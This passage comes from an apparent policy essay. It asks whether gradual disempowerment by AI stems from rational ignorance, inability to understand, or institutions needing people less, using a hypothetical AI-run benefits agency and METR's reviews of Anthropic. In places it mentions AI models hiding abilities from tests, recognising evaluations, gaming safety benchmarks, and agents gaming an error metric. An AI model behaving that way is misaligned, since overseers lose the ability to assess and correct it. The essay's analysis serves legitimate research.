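| A rewrite after every two hours of study | 0.57 | Keep each version for longer | 0.50 | 0.75 |

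Ten paid hours studying the agency with closed files raise her chance only from 0.50 to 0.53. Cutting the learning time from 5,000 hours to ten changes nothing if residents still don't study. A smaller cut doesn't help much either. If the city reduced the learning time by 99 percent, to 50 hours, ten paid hours would raise her chance only to 0.57.

Simplifying a system can give someone with real influence a reason to study it. The resident with the deciding vote had no reason to study the complex agency, but she would start if learning it took less than about 80 hours, because her first hour of study would then be worth more than $25 to her. An ordinary voter still wouldn't start, however simple the agency was.

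Proofs don't fit in the table, because a resident who trusts the checker needs to understand only the property that was proved. She, and perhaps even the bus driver, could read in the newspaper that the agency's payments match the rule book for every household of up to eight people.

The city may not know which row it is in. *Frictions or Mental Gaps* (Handel and Schwartzstein, 2018), a review of research on consumers who ignore useful information, discusses when this matters. People may ignore information because of frictions, which include the effort of searching and rational inattention, or because of mental gaps, such as false beliefs or a relevant fact not coming to mind. The caseworker ignores the files because of a friction, while the bus driver's reason is closer to a mental gap. Most of the highly cited papers in the field assume one mechanism or lump several together.

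According to Handel and Schwartzstein, policymakers need to know the cause when they try to remove a particular friction or gap. They need it less when they steer people directly towards a better outcome, by regulation or by changing what happens if people do nothing. For example, whether a clearer letter from the city leads claimants to appeal depends on why they weren't appealing. But if an independent office automatically rechecks every refusal and pays what the agency owes, claimants get their money whether they were busy, unaware of their rights or confused by the rules.

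But the office has to know the right amount. If the office can't see the agency's files either, or if the agency's decisions are too complex for anyone to check, the office will be no more able to work out the amount than the claimants were. Handel and Schwartzstein write about consumers who could have used available information, so they don't need to address this case.

### What simplification costs

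A simpler system may make more mistakes but leave fewer uncorrected. Suppose the complex agents get payments wrong for 4 percent of 100,000 households and a simpler system gets them wrong for 5 percent, or 1,000 more. If claimants spotted only 10 percent of the complex agents' errors and got them corrected, 3,600 households would still have the wrong payment. If they understood the simpler system well enough to get 40 percent of its errors corrected, 3,000 would. The simpler system would do better as long as claimants caught more than 28 percent of its mistakes. In medicine, a patient can seldom spot a wrong diagnosis and an appeal may come too late, so the complex system could easily do better.

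Simpler rules can also be cruder. A flat benefit of $200 a month per person is easy to calculate and prove correct, but it ignores the needs of a family with a disabled child and high medical bills. The agency could meet its stated purpose perfectly and still treat that family worse than before. Voters may prefer the flat payment anyway, but it would change how much families receive as well as make the system easier to check.

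People may also trust a simple system too much. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 people used a model, mostly to predict the prices of New York flats. Those who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting what it would do, but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that people had too much information to deal with. The agency's reviewers might similarly miss one absurd fact among the twenty on a tidy form. The city could test this by planting the same faults in the old and new versions and counting how many its reviewers caught in each.

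## Which explanation fits the fear of gradual disempowerment

If the city made its benefits agency simple and paid residents to study it, most of them could find out whether it underpays large families, but they might still have no way to make the agency stop. The fear of gradual disempowerment is both that people might lose track of what their institutions do and that whoever runs those institutions might no longer need to care what people think.

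### Why institutions need people

Kulveit and colleagues use a cup of coffee to explain why economies mostly give people what they want. A customer in a rich country can buy one on almost any day because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she has money because somebody wants her work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and pay for work has made up about 60 percent for more than a century.

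Governments also need people. Rulers who needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to fund schools and grant political rights. Kulveit and colleagues contrast these rulers with those of rentier states, who get most of their revenue from sources such as oil and can give their citizens less attention. Even dictators have needed human police officers, who can refuse an order.

If AI did most of the work, these pressures would weaken. Workers would earn less and have less to spend. The government would collect its taxes from AI profits, and automated police could break up protests before they grew. People could still vote and boycott companies, but Kulveit and colleagues think such deliberate controls may matter less than institutions' everyday dependence on people. They think we overlook this dependence because nobody has ever lived without it.

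Taxing AI companies to pay everybody an income might move the problem elsewhere. People could go on buying coffee, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. The companies could also spend some of their profits lobbying against the tax. People might grow richer and still lose influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to afford land, energy and food.

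All of this is a forecast. Oil-funded states are the nearest thing to evidence for it, but they still employ human soldiers and officials, so they show only what happens when a government needs its people somewhat less.

### Which mechanisms depend on ignorance

The table sorts the main mechanisms by cause. The last column imagines that everybody understood the systems involved.

| Mechanism | Main cause | Would it continue? |
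|---|---|---|
| AI works too fast, on too large a scale and in too complex a way for people to oversee | Inability to understand | Probably not |
| AI drafts and interprets laws that citizens can't follow | Inability to understand | Probably not |
| AI-made media exploit psychological weaknesses | Partly ignorance | In part |
| Firms and agencies drop human review because it is slow and expensive | Competition and cost | Yes, unless they agreed to keep it |
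| Firms and workers stop investing in skills that AI may replace | Competition and cost | Yes, in most cases |
| People lose their wages and their buying power | Institutions need people less | Yes |
| The government lives on taxes from AI profits | Institutions need people less | Yes |
| AI replaces soldiers and police | Institutions need people less | Yes |

Five of the eight would continue, although counting them says nothing about how much each one matters.

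An agency can drop human review even when it understands the consequences. Imagine that one company offers to run the benefits agency for $12 million a year with human reviewers, who would prevent $5 million a year in underpayments, and another offers to run it for $10 million without them. A city council that knew all this might still take the cheaper offer, because the city would save $2 million while poor families would lose the $5 million. Competing firms face similar pressure. Each may know that they would all be safer with human oversight, but drop it anyway for fear that a rival will do so first.

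Rational ignorance appears in the argument mainly as an effect rather than a cause. Kulveit and colleagues note that people engage less with politics in states that don't tax them. Downs's inequality offers one explanation, because people gain less from studying the issues before a vote that the government may ignore. If a survey found both ignorant citizens and an unresponsive government, it couldn't show which came first.

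Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Paul Christiano for the claim that people couldn't oversee AI labour. In a 2019 essay, *What Failure Looks Like*, Christiano worried that AI would make people much better at achieving what they can measure, such as a fall in reported crime, than at achieving what they actually want, such as less crime. At first people would notice the difference and correct the measure, but as the systems became more complex, finding the right correction would become too hard for human reasoning.

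The agency's official error rate is a measure of this kind. If the city started counting wrongful refusals as errors, the agents might improve the figure by making the application form so tedious that eligible families gave up before anyone could refuse them. The city could correct that too, if somebody noticed. The people in Christiano's scenario are already trying to stay in control, so paying them to try harder would help less than giving them AI assistants they had good reason to trust.

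Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes how incentives lead to inability. In this account, AI systems that choose what people see keep drawing attention to dramatic short-term problems. Institutions under pressure to respond treat human deliberation as a bottleneck and bypass it. Analysts who could have foreseen slower problems leave, or their managers move them to the latest emergency. Eventually nobody has the expertise to challenge the AI's decisions, although people still vote and officials keep their formal authority.

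In Sahoo's simulation of this process, human capacity fell past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years without safeguards, and within 25 to 35 years when people could contest decisions and high-impact problems had a guaranteed share of attention. These dates deserve little weight because they come from the equations Sahoo chose, not from the history of any institution. The sequence is plausible, though, and paying residents to study would not interrupt it, because the officials who drop human judgement know they are doing so. Sahoo would instead protect the budgets of institutions that plan ahead, and would require people to deliberate over some important decisions even when AI is faster. The benefits agency, for example, might have human caseworkers decide one appeal in twenty so that somebody there always knew how to decide them.

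### Three changes to the agency

The complex version of the agency has a learning time of 500 hours and gets new agents every four weeks. If the city paid a resident to study it full time, she would have 160 hours with each version and reach a 0.61 chance of judging it correctly. If the city made the agency simple but did not pay her, she would stay at 0.50. If it did both, she would reach 0.90.

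Her influence also depends on whether the city acts on residents' judgements. Let $r$ be the chance that the city changes the agency when residents conclude that it is faulty, and assume that they all reach the same conclusion and that the city makes no changes otherwise. If the agency really is faulty, the chance of a change is $rq$. If it works properly, they still call for a change with probability $1-q$, and the city makes one with probability $r(1-q)$. The difference,

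$$rq - r(1-q) = r(2q-1)$$

measures how far their judgement steers the agency. When $q$ is 0.5 the difference is zero, because residents demand changes just as often when nothing is wrong.

The table compares two cities. The first relies on its residents' taxes and work, and acts on nine in ten of their conclusions. The second relies on a levy on AI companies and acts on one in ten.

| Change to the agency | Chance of judging it correctly | Influence where the city needs residents | Influence where it doesn't |
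|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone gets paid to study it | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| It becomes simple | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

In the first city, ignorance is most of the problem, and the two changes together nearly solve it. In the second city, residents who understand the agency very well have less than half the influence that residents of the first get from payment alone.

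The figures understate the benefit of payment, because they leave out the chance that residents' mistakes would cancel out in a vote. But people who study the same published documents probably share most of their mistakes.

Understanding can also make officials more responsive. When De Liban worked out how the Arkansas home-care algorithm operated, he could take his case to a court with the power to overrule the state. One person's knowledge was enough because an independent institution was willing to act on it. A resident of the second city would need a court, newspaper or rival politician not dependent on the same levy.

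### Officials who understand everything

Even with the city's files, authority and a salary, a single official working full time would understand the complex agency no better than the paid resident would. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who still pass the laws but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Paying these politicians more would not free them from this dependence, but simplifying the law might.

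With both changes, officials could judge the agency accurately and still have few attractive alternatives to it. If the city had dismissed its caseworkers years before, it would need to recruit and train new ones while a hundred thousand households waited for their money. Meanwhile, a neighbouring city with cheaper AI agents could offer lower taxes.

Officials could also use their understanding against residents. According to Kulveit and colleagues, AI appeals to governments that value control because it doesn't refuse orders on principle or build a rival power base, as long as they can control it. A mayor who knew exactly how the agents worked could have them delay payments in districts that voted against him, an instruction that a human caseworker might have leaked. In that city, teaching officials more about the agency without teaching residents would leave residents worse off.

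### What specialists could find out about Anthropic

Specialist evaluators have the training that most residents lack, and studying AI is already their job. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several risk assessments by the AI company Anthropic. METR's reviews concern AI models rather than public agencies, but they give some idea of what stops well-informed outsiders from reaching a firm conclusion.

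Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers don't want). Anthropic lists several ways it could be wrong. For example, the models might have hidden abilities that its tests missed, or they might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If the models become more capable,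 METR will lose its main reason to be reassured, even if it understands them as well as before.

Limited access explains some of this uncertainty. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. The public knew even less, since Anthropic left out of the public version examples that led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

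Anthropic has since given outsiders more access. On 15 October it announced that it had begun to give six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company computers and a place to work, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

Better access did not remove all the uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version, so outside readers could not see it. METR and Anthropic could, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to put it together.

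METR could still draw some conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected the company to revise the text. A badly supported argument is easier to repair than an incomprehensible system. (The October review and the November assessments deal with different risks, so they don't measure exactly how much METR gained from better access.)

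None of this proves that specialists cannot understand the models. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes the science of losing control of AI as nascent at best. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. When a model does well on a safety benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training has made the model safer or taught it to game the benchmark. Better experiments could change this. If evaluators with full access and plenty of time remain just as uncertain despite better experiments, inability will become a much better explanation.

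Evaluators may also come to rely on the systems they evaluate. Kulveit and colleagues expect meaningful review of AI decisions to require more AI, and Anthropic's report already includes a review of the risk assessment by its model Claude. A second opinion from AI can be useful, but nobody can verify it the way they can verify a mathematical proof.

The three changes would affect METR and residents differently. More money would let METR hire more evaluators, though its current ones are already motivated. If models were easier to inspect, the evidence would be less ambiguous. With both changes, METR might reach firm conclusions, but it would still need somebody to act on them.

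Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank can't remove those supervisors. METR still has some influence because it can embarrass Anthropic by publishing what it finds, though how much depends on whether customers, investors or governments respond.

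### Institutions that nobody has ever understood

Someone might reply that people have always lived under institutions they don't understand. Lippmann thought that nobody understood modern society as a whole, and the coffee drinker knows almost nothing about shipping insurance. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) puts AI in the same broad category as electricity and the internet, which few users could explain.

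Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make this reply more precise. In their view, people have meaningful agency if suitable institutions let them shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. They don't have to supervise every action or understand every component. People are permanently disempowered only if they lose this influence and every realistic way to regain it.

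By that standard, residents who can't explain the agents but can vote to replace them have not been disempowered. They still need to understand enough to judge results and know whom to hold responsible, which is much less than understanding every component. Residents can't usefully challenge a decision if they have no idea whether it was wrong, and in the table above, they have no influence when $q$ is 0.5, even where the city listens.

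The reply works well against the claim that complexity alone disempowers people, but less well against the claim that AI removes whatever kept complex institutions useful to people who didn't understand them. The coffee drinker doesn't need to understand the supply chain because everyone in it wants her money. If her income came from a government that needed nothing from her, she would have to rely on its goodwill.

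AI also changes how knowledge is spread around an institution. In a human agency, a caseworker knows why she refused a family, her supervisor knows about the pressure to save money, and an accountant knows where the savings went. None of them understands the whole agency, but a journalist could interview all three and learn a lot. If AI agents did all three jobs, perhaps no human would understand any part of the agency. There would also be no human caseworker who could refuse an unfair instruction or tell her neighbours about it.

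However, AI could make some institutions easier to understand. Agents could keep a complete record of every case and answer claimants' questions at any hour, which few human offices do. METR (2026) reports that current AI agents can recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, work that would take people weeks. With such help, an auditor might learn how a closed system behaves much faster than De Liban did in Arkansas. But someone would still have to want the audit, and the auditor would have to check the AI's findings.

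### Resistance and delay

Kulveit and colleagues may underestimate how strongly people would object. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises their scenario, and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for including only feedback that makes the danger worse. In both scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. The paper borrows an image from Roland's *War and Technology*, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

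In the city, a wave of wrongful refusals might lead to protests, a lawsuit and a new mayor who brings the caseworkers back. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to make protest less effective, but that would come late in the process. Before then, while the city still needs taxes and workers, residents who can see what is coming can refuse to cooperate. The criticism is most convincing about this earlier period.

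The critique also stresses that people respond to what they believe is happening. A healthy bank can fail because its customers think it will. Expecting disempowerment could also have large effects before AI can do most of what people fear. It might lead people to organise, or it might persuade them that resistance is pointless, which would make disempowerment more likely.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also doubt that technology alone will determine what happens. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. For example, AI might speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They describe institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended research,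 expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced.

If they are right, the city might take fifteen years to hand over its agency instead of two. Residents would have several elections to change course and more time to learn how the agents work. But a slow handover doesn't remove the incentives behind it. A city that replaced one in fifteen of its original caseworkers every year would still have none left after fifteen years, and no single year's cut would look like a turning point. Kulveit and colleagues also expect organisations that keep strict human oversight to lose out to competitors, so competition may also weaken the bottlenecks that slow AI down. Whether those bottlenecks hold depends partly on the law, because no city could save money by dismissing human reviewers if every city had to keep them.

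### Findings that would favour each explanation

Rational ignorance would look like the main problem if ordinary people who were paid and given access soon learned to find faults in AI-run agencies, and the agencies then corrected those faults. The test with hidden faults could show whether people learn to find them. To find out whether agencies correct them, researchers would have to record what happened after people reported real faults.

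It would be evidence of inability if evaluators with full access, good tools and many months to work still missed faults that engineers had planted. The evidence would be stronger if they missed more of these faults with each generation of models. An evaluator's finding that the evidence is ambiguous is a weaker sign of inability, because the next experiment might settle the question.

If agencies left well-documented faults uncorrected, neither rational ignorance nor an inability to understand the systems would explain it well. Researchers could measure how long cities take to fix a fault after a newspaper reports it, and compare cities that get most of their revenue from residents with cities that don't. If the cities were otherwise similar, a longer delay in the second group would support the claim that governments neglect people they don't need.

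The order of events matters too. If residents stopped following the agency while officials still answered every complaint, their inattention might have helped cause their loss of influence. If they lost interest only after officials stopped answering, their inattention was more likely a result of that loss.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes. These figures would measure how much people had handed over to AI, but not whether they could take it back. A city could test that by having human staff run part of its benefits agency without AI for one month a year. If several cities gave their agencies to AI, discovered serious faults and successfully returned the work to people, that would count against the forecast of gradual disempowerment itself.
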